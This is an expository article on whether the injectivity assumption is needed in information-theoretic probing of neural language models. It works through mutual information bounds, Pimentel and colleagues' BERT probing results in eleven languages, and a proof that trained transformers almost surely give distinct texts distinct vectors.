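# The injectivity assumption in information-theoretic probing of neural representations

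## What does a probe measure, and what does it mean for a representation to be injective?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activity carries about its input. At each layer, a language model computes a vector of activations for each word (or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers call this long list of numbers a representation. A probe is a second model, usually much smaller, trained on examples with known answers to predict some property of the text from the representation alone. The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the representation carries information about the property.

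"Information" in probing can be meant loosely or as a quantity in bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proposed the second reading, in which a probe estimates the mutual information between the representation and the property. The theorems of information theory then apply to probing, and one of them has an awkward consequence. If the network never gives two different texts the same vector, the vector holds exactly as much information about any property as the text does, regardless of what the network has learned. A map is injective if it always sends different inputs to different outputs, and the same paper introduced the assumption that language models are injective.

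### One word, two tags

The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", as the surrounding words show. BERT, the language model that Pimentel and colleagues probed, computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so "love" can get a different vector in each sentence. The probe takes only that vector as input and outputs a probability for each part-of-speech tag, say 0.9 for noun and 0.1 for verb. Training adjusts the probe until the tags that human annotators chose get high probabilities, and the researcher then scores it on sentences outside the training set.

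*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a second example, in which a probe uses the first hidden layer of an English–French translation model to predict whether the input is English or French. If the probe's error settles at a low value, that is evidence that the layer encodes the input's language. A mediocre score is harder to interpret because it may reflect a poor representation or a weak probe, and researchers still disagree about how to address this. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the probe to be as simple as possible, so that its success can be attributed to the representation, while others want the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the representation. A few definitions separate the probe's contribution from the representation's.

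### From entropy to the probe bound

Let T be the property (here the tag), S the text and R the representation. When R is the vector of a single word, S stands for the text together with the word's position in it. The entropy of T is the average uncertainty about it, in bits, before anyone looks at the text:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If noun and verb are equally likely, H(T) is 1 bit. If nouns make up 90% of cases, it is about 0.47 bits, and if every case is a noun, it is zero.

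The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once R is known. For each vector r, take the entropy of the tag probabilities p(t|r), then average over vectors according to how often they occur. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Mutual information is zero when the vector provides no information about the tag, and it equals H(T) when the vector determines the tag. The p in these formulas is the true distribution of texts and tags, which is unknown. Mutual information therefore describes what the vector would tell an ideal observer who knows p and has unlimited computation. Such an observer learns as much from a vector in which the tag is scrambled but recoverable as from one in which it is easy to read.

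A probe q is a substitute for the unknown p(t|r). Its score is its cross-entropy, written H_q(T|R): the average of −log₂ q(t|r), where t is the correct tag. To connect this to mutual information, start from the conditional entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p(t|r), and both multiply and divide by q inside the logarithm. With E for the average under the true distribution,

H(T|R) = E[−log₂ q(t|r)] − E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]

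The first term is the probe's cross-entropy. The second average, taken for one fixed r, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true tag probabilities and the probe's, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(T;R) = [H(T) − H_q(T|R)] + E[KL(p(·|r) ‖ q(·|r))]

The bracket is the probe estimate, which a researcher can compute. What follows it is the probe's own error, which nobody can compute without knowing p. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree; MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* has the short proof. So the probe estimate is a lower bound: in expectation it cannot exceed the mutual information, and it falls short by exactly the KL term. (On a finite test set the average can stray a little to either side.)

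For English, with 16 tags, Pimentel and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.61 bits and a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits for their best probe on BERT's vectors, which gives a mutual information estimate of 3.38 bits. Since H(T|R) cannot be negative, the KL error is at most 0.23 bits, and the true mutual information lies between 3.38 and 3.61 bits, ignoring sampling error. For each such estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying size and kept the one that did best on validation data, because on this view a better probe is always preferable, however complex. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) reaches the same kind of bound by another route and also argues that a bigger probe is likely to bring the estimate closer to the mutual information, without changing the mutual information itself.

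*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, still treats the performance of a logistic-regression probe as an approximation to mutual information. The bound gives the direction of the approximation's error only for cross-entropy scores. The study plots a ranking score, for which the identity above does not hold.

### What processing can lose

A frozen network is a function: the same text always produces the same vector, so R = f(S). The data-processing inequality says that applying a function to a variable cannot increase its information about anything else:

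I(T;S) ≥ I(T;f(S))

Tulsiani (2025) proves this case in *Information and Coding Theory*. S determines f(S), so H(T|S) equals H(T|S,f(S)). Conditioning on f(S) alone can raise the uncertainty about T but never lower it, so H(T|S) ≤ H(T|f(S)). Subtracting both sides from H(T) gives I(T;f(S)) ≤ I(T;S).

The same reasoning applies from layer to layer, since each layer is a function of the one before. Yet probe scores often rise with depth. In a 24-layer speech model, Choi and colleagues found that a linear probe's estimate of the information about word identity peaked in the middle layers. Their explanation is that the true information falls or stays level while the words become easier for a linear probe to separate, which shrinks the KL error. This is plausible, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that the true information can't rise here, because they averaged each layer's vectors over time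 before probing, and the average at one layer is not a function of the average at the layer below.

Now suppose that f is injective. Then some function g undoes it and returns every text from its vector, g(f(s)) = s. Apply the inequality a second time, to g:

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;g(R)) = I(T;S)

The two ends are the same quantity, so everything between them is equal too, and R carries exactly as much information about T as S does. For the argument to hold, g only has to exist. It could be a lookup table with a row for every possible text.

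### Four sentences

Suppose there are four equally likely inputs: (1) "love is blind", (2) "greed can blind love", (3) "they love music" and (4) "we love rain". The tags of "love" are N, N, V and V, so H(T) is 1 bit. The grammatical role of "love" is subject in the first sentence, object in the second and main verb in the other two, so the entropy of the role is 1.5 bits. A collision occurs when two different inputs receive exactly the same vector, and how much information is lost depends on which inputs collide.

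| Vectors for "love" | Injective? | Bits about the tag | Bits about the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four different | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 collide (a noun and a verb) | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 collide (two nouns) | No | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 collide (two verbs) | No | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the shared vector occurs half the time, and noun and verb are then equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is ½ × 1 bit + ½ × 0 bits, which leaves half a bit of information out of one. No probe can recover the other half. The best probe assigns noun and verb equal probability on the shared vector, which makes its KL error zero and its estimate 0.5. A probe that assigns 0.9 to noun there, and is certain and right about the other two vectors, has a cross-entropy of 0.87 bits. Its estimate is 0.13 and its KL error is 0.37, which again add up to 0.5. Both probes have an expected accuracy of 75%,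 so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. Choi and colleagues show more generally that accuracy only loosely constrains the amount of information.

If the map instead gives the two nouns the same representation, it is no longer injective, but the representation still carries the full bit of information about the tag. Injectivity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for keeping all the information about T.

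To get the exact condition, write I(T;S|R) for the information that the text would still add about T for someone who already has the vector. The chain rule for mutual information splits what S and R jointly carry about T in either order:

I(T;S) + I(T;R|S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S|R)

The second term on the left is zero, because a person who has the text learns nothing more from a function of it. What remains is

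I(T;S) − I(T;R) = I(T;S|R)

The loss is the information about T that the text S could still add to R. It is zero if and only if T is independent of S given R, meaning that texts can share a vector only if they have the same probabilities for T. Statisticians call such an R a sufficient statistic, a concept R. A. Fisher introduced in the 1920s, according to the notes *Sufficient Statistics*. An injective map meets the condition trivially because the vector determines the text.

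The condition always depends on the property. Merging the two nouns loses no information about the tag but loses half a bit about the role. Only a map that is injective on the set of texts with nonzero probability preserves all information about every property, because the identity of the text is itself a property, and any collision loses information about it. When two texts collide, the loss is at most one bit times their combined probability, so a collision between two very rare sentences barely changes I(T;R).

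### Texts are countable, vectors are not

Transformers, the networks behind BERT and nearly all current language models, contain steps that map different vectors to the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each one and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, observes that the linear maps and attention operations in a transformer are also non-injective, and concludes that such models are not strictly invertible.

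Strict here means injective on the whole continuous space of vectors that a layer could receive. The mutual information I(T;R) depends only on the vectors that texts produce, because all the probability is on texts. The vocabulary is finite and every text is a finite string, so the set of possible texts is countable, meaning they could all go in one numbered list. As Pimentel and colleagues point out, the vectors that a fixed network can produce are therefore countable too, although the space around them is not. Layer normalisation maps two texts to the same vector only if their vectors at that step differ by the same amount in every coordinate, or in some other way that the step erases.

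A small example shows how much the two senses can differ. The map that sends each point (x, y) of the plane to the number x + √2·y is far from injective on the plane, because it sends whole lines of points to the same number. But it is injective on the points with whole-number coordinates, because √2 is irrational. An ideal observer with infinite precision could therefore identify each of these infinitely many points from its number, even though the map reduces two dimensions to one. Some of the numbers are so close together that a computer's finite precision would make them hard to distinguish.

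Counting shows that every text could have its own vector, but not that it does, since a network that returned zero for everything would also have a countable set of inputs. For a finite collection of texts, Badger's check is simply that the number of different outputs must equal the number of different inputs. He expects practically every current combination of model and dataset to pass. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) likewise urge researchers to think of a language model as a map on sequences of tokens, and prove that this map is almost surely injective for a large class of transformers.

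Injectivity in this sense is a weak property, because it guarantees that an inverse exists but not that anyone can find it. Badger therefore adds a practical definition, which counts a model as invertible only if the inverse can be found with a feasible amount of computing. He sets that limit at about 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. He trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from the vector at the last position of a small transformer. The decoder got about 5.0% of the tokens right when the transformer had been trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% when it was untrained. If no two texts produce the same vector, an ideal observer would recover every token from these vectors.

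## Which results of information-theoretic probing need the assumption?

Pimentel and colleagues assume injectivity only in their Assumption 1, which states that every contextualised embedding, the vector BERT computes for a word in its sentence, is unique. For any sentences s and s′ and positions i and j, the vectors BERT(s)ᵢ and BERT(s′)ⱼ must differ whenever the sentences or the positions differ. So no other word in any sentence can have the same vector as "love" in "love is blind", and a word that occurs twice in one sentence must get two different vectors. The assumption covers every string of words over the vocabulary, including strings that nobody would write.

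### Why the authors call it mild

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that BERT can produce only countably many vectors in an uncountable space, so the chance that two of them coincide is "infinitesimally small". They add in a footnote that even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would never repeat.

The footnote is right for independent draws. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution are equal with probability zero. A countable collection of draws contains countably many pairs, and a countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero, so the probability that any two draws in the collection are equal is also zero.

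BERT's vectors aren't independent draws, because one set of weights computes all of them. For given weights, two sentences either collide or they don't. Arguing from the number of sentences and the size of the space can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose each word in the vocabulary has a randomly drawn Gaussian vector, and a sentence is represented by the average of its words' vectors. The sentences are countable, the space is uncountable and the word vectors are random, yet "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same average in every draw. Counting only makes an accidental collision seem unlikely. A proof would have to treat the weights as random and show, for each pair of texts, that the weights under which they collide have probability zero.

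Another footnote sets aside the limited precision of floating-point numbers. A computer can store only finitely many different vectors of a given size, so the comparison of countable with uncountable sets does not apply to them.

### From the vector back to the word

If every vector is unique, one could in principle list every vector BERT can produce alongside its word. This list defines a function from vectors to words, which Pimentel and colleagues call id. The function has no inverse, because a word such as "love" has a different vector in every sentence.

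They combine id with a second function, e, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. This can be a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the coordinate reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else, or a random vector chosen in advance. It can also come from fastText, a method that learns one vector per word from raw text and takes the word's spelling into account. The combination c(R) = e(id(R)) is a control function: it discards the context and keeps the word. Pimentel and colleagues adapted the idea from the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which give each word a random label and test whether a probe can learn it. With W for the word,

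I(T;R) ≥ I(T;id(R)) = I(T;W) ≥ I(T;e(W))

Both inequalities are instances of the data-processing inequality. A contextual vector therefore holds at least as much information about the tag as any context-free vector of the same word.

The gain is the difference between the two:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

Pimentel and colleagues prove that the gain equals I(T;R|c(R)), the information about T that the vector R adds when the control c(R) is already known. The gain is therefore never negative, because conditional mutual information is never negative.

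### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states only that BERT's output cannot provide more information about T than the sentence does, which would hold for any network. Its proof establishes the stronger result that I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S)). Under Assumption 1, different sentences have different sequences of vectors, so an inverse exists, and the equality follows from the two-step argument already given for injective maps. The proof does not depend on anything specific to BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the equality that looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical" under their definition of probing, since the answer is known in advance.

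In this proof, BERT(S) is the whole sequence of vectors, one for each word, whereas a part-of-speech probe takes a single vector as input. Assumption 1 is stronger than necessary for the sequence. If each vector determines its own word, applying id to the vectors in order recovers the sentence, even if "love" has the same vector in many sentences. In the extreme case of one-hot vectors, the sequence still determines the sentence, so Theorem 1 holds for it, even though the one-hot vector of a single word carries no information about context.

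For a single vector, the equality is far more demanding. That vector has to identify the entire sentence and the word's position in it, or at least preserve everything in them that bears on T. Pimentel and colleagues rely on this stronger form when they interpret the gain. By the same reasoning that gave them id, they posit a function from one word's vector back to its whole sentence. With perfect probes the gain is then

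I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W)

which is how much the sentence adds to the word. BERT no longer appears in the formula. A perfect probe would measure how much context matters for tagging English or Turkish, and every injective network would give the same number.

### What each result requires

| Result | What it requires of the representation |
|---|---|
| The probe estimate is at most I(T;R), in expectation | Nothing |
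| The probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives the tightest estimate | Nothing |
| I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S) | R is a function of the text |
| The true gain over word identity is never negative | R determines the word |
| All the vectors of a sentence together hold as much about T as the sentence does | Each vector determines its word |
| One word's vector holds as much about T as the sentence does | R is injective, or at least a sufficient statistic for T |
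| The true gain depends only on the language and the labels | R is injective, or at least a sufficient statistic for T |

The first two rows follow from the identity that mutual information equals the probe estimate plus the KL error, which holds for any pair of variables. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to prefer the best-performing probe, however complex, therefore still holds even if BERT maps thousands of sentences to one vector, though the best probe would then approach a different quantity.

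In the row about the gain, the condition is sufficient, and the chain rule shows what happens without it. The information that R and W jointly carry about T can be split in either order, I(T;R) + I(T;W|R) = I(T;W) + I(T;R|W), and so

I(T;R) − I(T;W) = I(T;R|W) − I(T;W|R)

The true gain over the word's identity is the information about the probed property that the vector adds to the word, minus the information that the word adds to the vector. If the vector determines the word, the subtracted term is zero, so the gain cannot be negative. Otherwise, the gain can be positive or negative.

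### The experiment in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, a model trained on text in many languages. Their labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences annotated by hand for grammar, using one scheme across languages. Multilingual BERT splits some words into pieces, and they averaged the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word, so the assumption requires this average to be unique. The probes were feed-forward networks in which each hidden layer was half as wide as the one before. They used random search to choose the depth, width and dropout (random switching-off of units during training) of the 50 probes behind each estimate.

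The part-of-speech results are in bits. The BERT and fastText columns give the best probe's cross-entropy on the test set. The last column measures how ambiguous each word's tag is, using counts from the treebank without a probe.

| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | Estimated gain | Counted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
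| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.07 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

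BERT does better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in English its advantage is only 0.16 bits out of 3.61. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a word's identity mostly determines its part of speech, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor task for studying context.

BERT does better than fastText on dependency labels in every language. A dependency label names a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. For this task, the probe received the vectors of both words. The largest gain was in English, where the cross-entropy was 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. The difference of 0.55 bits is about 12% of the labels' 4.48 bits of entropy. The smallest gain was 0.05 bits, in Turkish.

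Pimentel and colleagues take 12% as a sign that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. But the percentage depends heavily on the denominator, which here is 4.48 bits. The words alone account for most of those bits, and no representation can add information that the baseline already has. BERT removed more than half of the 1.00 bit that the fastText probe left unexplained.

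### Where the negative gains come from

A negative gain looks like a violation of the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues blame probe error. The true gain differs from the estimated one by the KL errors of the two probes:

G = estimated gain + KL(BERT probe) − KL(baseline probe)

For Turkish, the estimated gain is −0.13 bits. If the true gain is zero or more, the BERT probe's error must exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. This is possible because the BERT probe's total cross-entropy, which includes this error, is 0.36 bits.

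The one-hot baseline shows how large probe errors can get. A one-hot vector determines the word, and so does a fastText vector if no two words share one. Both then carry the same information about the tag, I(T;W). Yet in Turkish the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with fastText and 0.88 bits with one-hot vectors, so at least 0.65 bits of the one-hot figure must be probe error, leaving sampling error aside. Much of it probably comes from words absent from the training data, for which a one-hot probe can only guess. An error of 0.13 bits in the BERT probe would be small by comparison.

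This explanation presupposes that the true gain can't be negative, and hence that BERT's vector determines the word. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a representation whose true gain is negative because it encodes only those parts of speech that the word's identity leaves open. Suppose "sofa" (always a noun) and "hear" (always a verb) each make up three eighths of the words in a corpus. The remaining quarter is "love", half the time as a noun and half as a verb. The tag has 1 bit of entropy, and the word provides 0.75 bits of it. The representation has one vector for "love" as a noun, another for "love" as a verb, and a third that "sofa" and "hear" share. It resolves every ambiguous case, but it provides only 0.25 bits about the tag. The true gain is therefore −0.5 bits, so improving the probe wouldn't remove the negative result.

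The eleven-language estimates are compatible with both explanations. Control tasks give some independent evidence on whether a contextual vector determines its word, because a probe can learn each word's random label only by recovering the word. Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an older contextual model than BERT. Their probe with one hidden layer predicted 92.8% of the random labels correctly from ELMo's first contextual layer. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran a slightly larger probe on every layer of ELMo. Its accuracy was 96.3% on the context-free input layer, 91.9% on the first contextual layer and 89.4% on the second. Most words are therefore recoverable from these vectors. The decline could mean that some word identities are lost or that they become harder to extract, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. The ELMo results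 also don't establish whether multilingual BERT's vectors determine their words.

Treebank size alone does not explain the pattern. Marathi has the smallest treebank but a positive gain, while Finnish has more than 160,000 training words but a negative gain. Scarce data can still hurt probes on high-dimensional vectors such as BERT's. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, found that such probes did worse than a simple distribution over the labels when there was very little training data, which they attribute to overfitting. Probe error is the more likely cause of the negative gains, though the gains alone cannot establish this.

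Hewitt and colleagues remove the ambiguity about what the gain should be by giving the probe the baseline vector together with the contextual one. The pair determines the word by construction, so the true gain is I(T;R|W), which is never negative, without any assumption about the network. They used linear probes on ELMo, with its context-free layer as the baseline. For part of speech, the second contextual layer's gain rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits, so the baseline gave the linear probe about 0.04 bits that it could not get from the second layer alone. Again, that information may have been absent from the second layer, or present in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

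Positive estimates need the same caution because errors in the baseline probe inflate them. Korean has the largest estimated gain for part of speech, 0.27 bits, but its fastText probe left 0.60 bits of uncertainty where direct counting gives 0.14, so much of the gain could be probe error. Pimentel and colleagues warn that counting underestimates ambiguity when many words are rare, so the true gap between the probe's uncertainty and the word's ambiguity is probably smaller. English is the only language in which BERT's cross-entropy (0.23) is below the counted ambiguity (0.26). Because the count tends to be too low, this is good evidence that BERT's English vectors carry information about context that the word alone does not.

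### Who else relies on the assumption

Shortly before Assumption 1 was introduced, Hewitt and Liang remarked that if a representation is "a lossless encoding", a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Pimentel and colleagues cite this remark as a likely forerunner of their theorem.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, neither state the assumption nor use it. They rearrange the identity behind the probe bound:

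H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the representation is rich in information, measured by I(T;R), or because the probe's error, measured by the KL term, is small. Zhu and Rudzicz match these to Hewitt and Liang's two alternatives, that the representation encodes the structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues had called this a false dichotomy. Splitting the cross-entropy this way is valid for any representation, injective or not. Under Assumption 1, however, I(T;R) would be the same for every layer, so only the KL term could vary between layers.

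A later step in the same paper sits badly with injectivity. Zhu and Rudzicz subtract the cross-entropy on the real task from the cross-entropy on a control task. With C for a word's random label, this gives

H_q(C|R) − H_q(T|R) = H(C) − H(T) − I(C;R) + I(T;R) + KL(control probe) − KL(task probe)

They then treat the control task's labels C as independent of the representation R, which would make I(C;R) zero. But in Hewitt and Liang's design, C is a fixed function of the word, so if R determines the word, it also determines C, and I(C;R) takes its largest possible value, H(C). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a practical case in which a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. The paper questions the premise that randomness prevents a representation from encoding a control task.

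The slip matters little for Zhu and Rudzicz's main purpose, which is to choose among probes on one representation, because I(C;R) is the same for every probe. It would matter when comparing layers that preserve word identity to different degrees.

Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe, and this claim depends more heavily on independence. Their derivation treats the control probe's KL error as depending only on the labels. If R determines the word, that error is the probe's failure to memorise the labels, which varies with the size of the probe. Their experiments support the claim weakly. Across more than 10,000 configurations in English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation between the two criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion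 correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18.

Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, and they show that the expected saving cannot exceed I(T;R). Like the probe bound, this result holds for any representation, so it does not need the injectivity assumption.

Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, do need an invertible map, but for the property rather than the representation. They estimate the mutual information between BERT's vectors and an entire grammatical graph, such as a sentence's syntax tree, by first converting the graph into vectors. If that conversion gives different graphs the same vectors, their method measures information about the merged version, which cannot exceed the information about the original.

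Hou and Sachan tested the conversion by training networks to predict the graph's links from its vectors. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a real link ranks above a false one. The best network reached 0.98 for syntax trees and 0.93 for graphs of meaning, while a linear model reached 0.56 for both, barely above chance. The high scores show that the vectors keep most of the graph's structure, but an AUC below 1 does not prove that the conversion is invertible. The linear model's low score shows that a simple probe may find little of the structure even when a deeper one can recover nearly all of it.

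The papers that use Theorem 1 mostly treat its condition as minor. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, call it "a weak assumption", agree that under that assumption probing for performance alone is pointless, and propose scoring probes on accuracy and complexity together. By that measure, fastText sometimes appeared to encode more grammar than BERT, though its mutual information with grammar cannot be higher than BERT's if BERT's vectors determine their words. Pimentel and Cotterell write that the equality holds "under mild conditions". They attribute the problem to the definition of mutual information, which assumes an observer who knows the true distribution, and replace it with a measure for an observer who learns from limited data. Hewitt and colleagues are the most explicit, stating in a footnote that the equality depends on injectivity and that without it the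 representation may be strictly less informative than the text.

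## Do trained transformers give different texts different vectors?

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for decoder-only transformers, the weights that give two different texts the same vector have probability zero. The counting argument does not settle this. Decoder-only transformers are the left-to-right networks behind most current text generators. They compute a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) from that token and the ones before it, so only the vector at the last position, the last-token state, depends on the whole text.

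Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state of text s in a network with parameters θ. Suppose someone draws θ at random and trains the network for any finite number of steps. The theorem is that, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all texts up to the network's maximum length. The last-token state would then carry exactly as much information about any property as the text does.

### Collisions take up no volume

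Take two different texts s and s′ and consider the squared distance between their last-token states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two texts get the same vector exactly where h is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Matrix products and exponentials are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions. A quotient of analytic functions is also analytic if its denominator is never zero. In layer normalisation, a small positive constant under the square root keeps the denominator above zero.

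An analytic function can't be zero throughout one region and non-zero elsewhere. If it is zero throughout a region, all its derivatives are zero there, so its power series is zero, which makes the function zero across the whole parameter space. A stronger theorem is that the zeros of an analytic function have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, unless the function is zero everywhere.

A network with a single weight θ shows how this works. It multiplies its input by θ and applies GELU, a common activation function that multiplies a number x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The inputs 1 and 2 then produce GELU(θ) and GELU(2θ), and

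h(θ) = (GELU(2θ) − GELU(θ))²

This is zero only at θ = 0 and θ ≈ −0.515. A weight drawn from a Gaussian distribution has probability zero of equaling either value.

ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is not analytic because it has a kink at zero. With ReLU, the outputs are max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ). Both are zero for every negative θ, so half of all Gaussian draws produce a collision.

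### Why non-injective steps need not cause collisions

A transformer can be injective even if some of its components aren't. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that components such as layer normalisation aren't injective, which is a common reason for doubting that transformers are. GELU isn't injective either, since GELU(−0.515) and GELU(−1.03) are both about −0.156. But with inputs 1 and 2, the one-weight network passes −0.515 and −1.03 to GELU only if its weight has one exact value.

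The same holds in larger networks. For two texts to reach layer normalisation with vectors that differ by the same amount in all d coordinates, the weights would have to satisfy d − 1 equations exactly. Not every function that merges inputs requires such an exact match. In the ReLU example, a random weight can easily make both inputs negative, and ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero.

Trained transformers can give different texts different vectors even though universal-approximation theorems, the basis of a related objection, hold. These theorems show that, with suitable parameters, transformers can come as close as one likes to any continuous function, including functions that give many texts the same output. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the theorems don't show that random initialisation and training find such parameters. Even a network that closely approximates a many-to-one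 function can avoid collisions, for example by bringing the vectors of a thousand texts within a billionth of each other without making any two equal.

### One setting that separates the texts

The zero-set theorem doesn't rule out that h is zero everywhere, as it is for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" when a sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out for transformers by constructing, for each pair of texts, one parameter setting that gives the two texts different last-token states, though the setting need not resemble a trained network.

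The easy case is a pair of texts with different last tokens or different lengths. Each transformer block adds its output to its input, so a block whose parameters are all zero passes its input on unchanged. If every block is set this way, the last-token state is the last token's embedding (its initial vector) plus a vector for its position. Choosing different embeddings, or different position vectors, then gives the two texts different states.

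In the hard case, the texts have the same length and the same last token, as in "love is blind" and "greed is blind". The last position then has to pick up the difference from an earlier one, and a single attention head in the first block is enough for that:

1. Take three unit vectors e, p and q at right angles to one another, each with coordinates that sum to zero, so that layer normalisation only rescales them and their sums.
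2. Give "love" and "blind" the embedding e, and give every other word the zero vector. Add p at the first position where the texts differ, and q at the last position.
3. Set the head so that a position containing e attends to positions containing p, and so that it reads out how much of e it finds there.

The last position now puts almost all its attention on the first word. It receives a positive number if that word is "love" and zero if it is "greed". The other positions get too little attention to cancel the difference. All remaining heads and blocks are switched off, so the difference reaches the output.

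The construction as printed has a small gap. For the texts "a b" and "b b", it gives both a and b the embedding e, so the two texts get the same vector. Swapping the roles of the two texts fixes this, because b then gets e and a gets zero.

For every pair of different texts, the parameter settings that cause a collision therefore have measure zero. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs, so the settings that cause any collision at all also have measure zero. If the parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one no two texts collide.

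### Why training does not create collisions

Training could still move the parameters from typical settings into the exceptional set. Gradient descent with step size η replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss. If L(θ) = θ²/2 and η = 1, for example, the new value is θ − θ = 0 for every starting θ. If two texts get the same vector at θ = 0, every starting network has a collision after one step.

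To exclude this, Nikolaou and colleagues examine the Jacobian of the step, the matrix that describes how the step stretches or squeezes the parameter space near each point:

J(θ) = I − η∇²L(θ)

Where the determinant of J is non-zero, the step is locally invertible, so it may bend and stretch a region but doesn't flatten it. In the example, J is 1 − 1 = 0 everywhere. For a transformer trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the determinant is an analytic function of θ. By the same theorem, if the determinant is non-zero at one point, it is non-zero everywhere outside a set of measure zero.

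The point they choose has all parameters equal to zero. There the matrix of second derivatives has the eigenvalues ‖w‖ and −‖w‖, each d times, where d is the width of the vectors, and all its other eigenvalues are zero. The vector w is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus the target distribution for the next token. Hence

det J(0) = (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ

The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1, which is the range the theorem allows. (One lemma in this calculation is false in general, because its proof drops some mixed second derivatives of a product. These terms vanish when all parameters are zero, so the eigenvalues are correct.)

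It follows that, for any set of measure zero, the starting points from which one step leads into it also have measure zero. The distribution of the parameters therefore remains absolutely continuous (it has a density) after the step, and the same argument applies to the next step. The argument holds for any choice of training examples at each step, including small random batches.

The theorem covers only finitely many training steps, so training can push the vectors of two texts closer and closer together without violating it. Similarly, with the loss θ²/2 and a step size of ½, each step halves θ, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

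### The conditions, and how real models meet them

| Condition | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| Decoder-only network with a learned vector for each position, a width of at least 4 and an attention head in every block | Constructing a setting that separates two texts |
| Analytic activation functions and a positive constant in layer normalisation | Showing that collisions have measure zero |
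| Finite vocabulary and maximum length | Combining the results for finitely many pairs |
| Random initial parameters with a density | Avoiding sets of measure zero |
| Finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1 | Keeping the density during training |
| Exact arithmetic with real numbers | Every step |

The condition on activation functions is the easiest to check. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use analytic activation functions.

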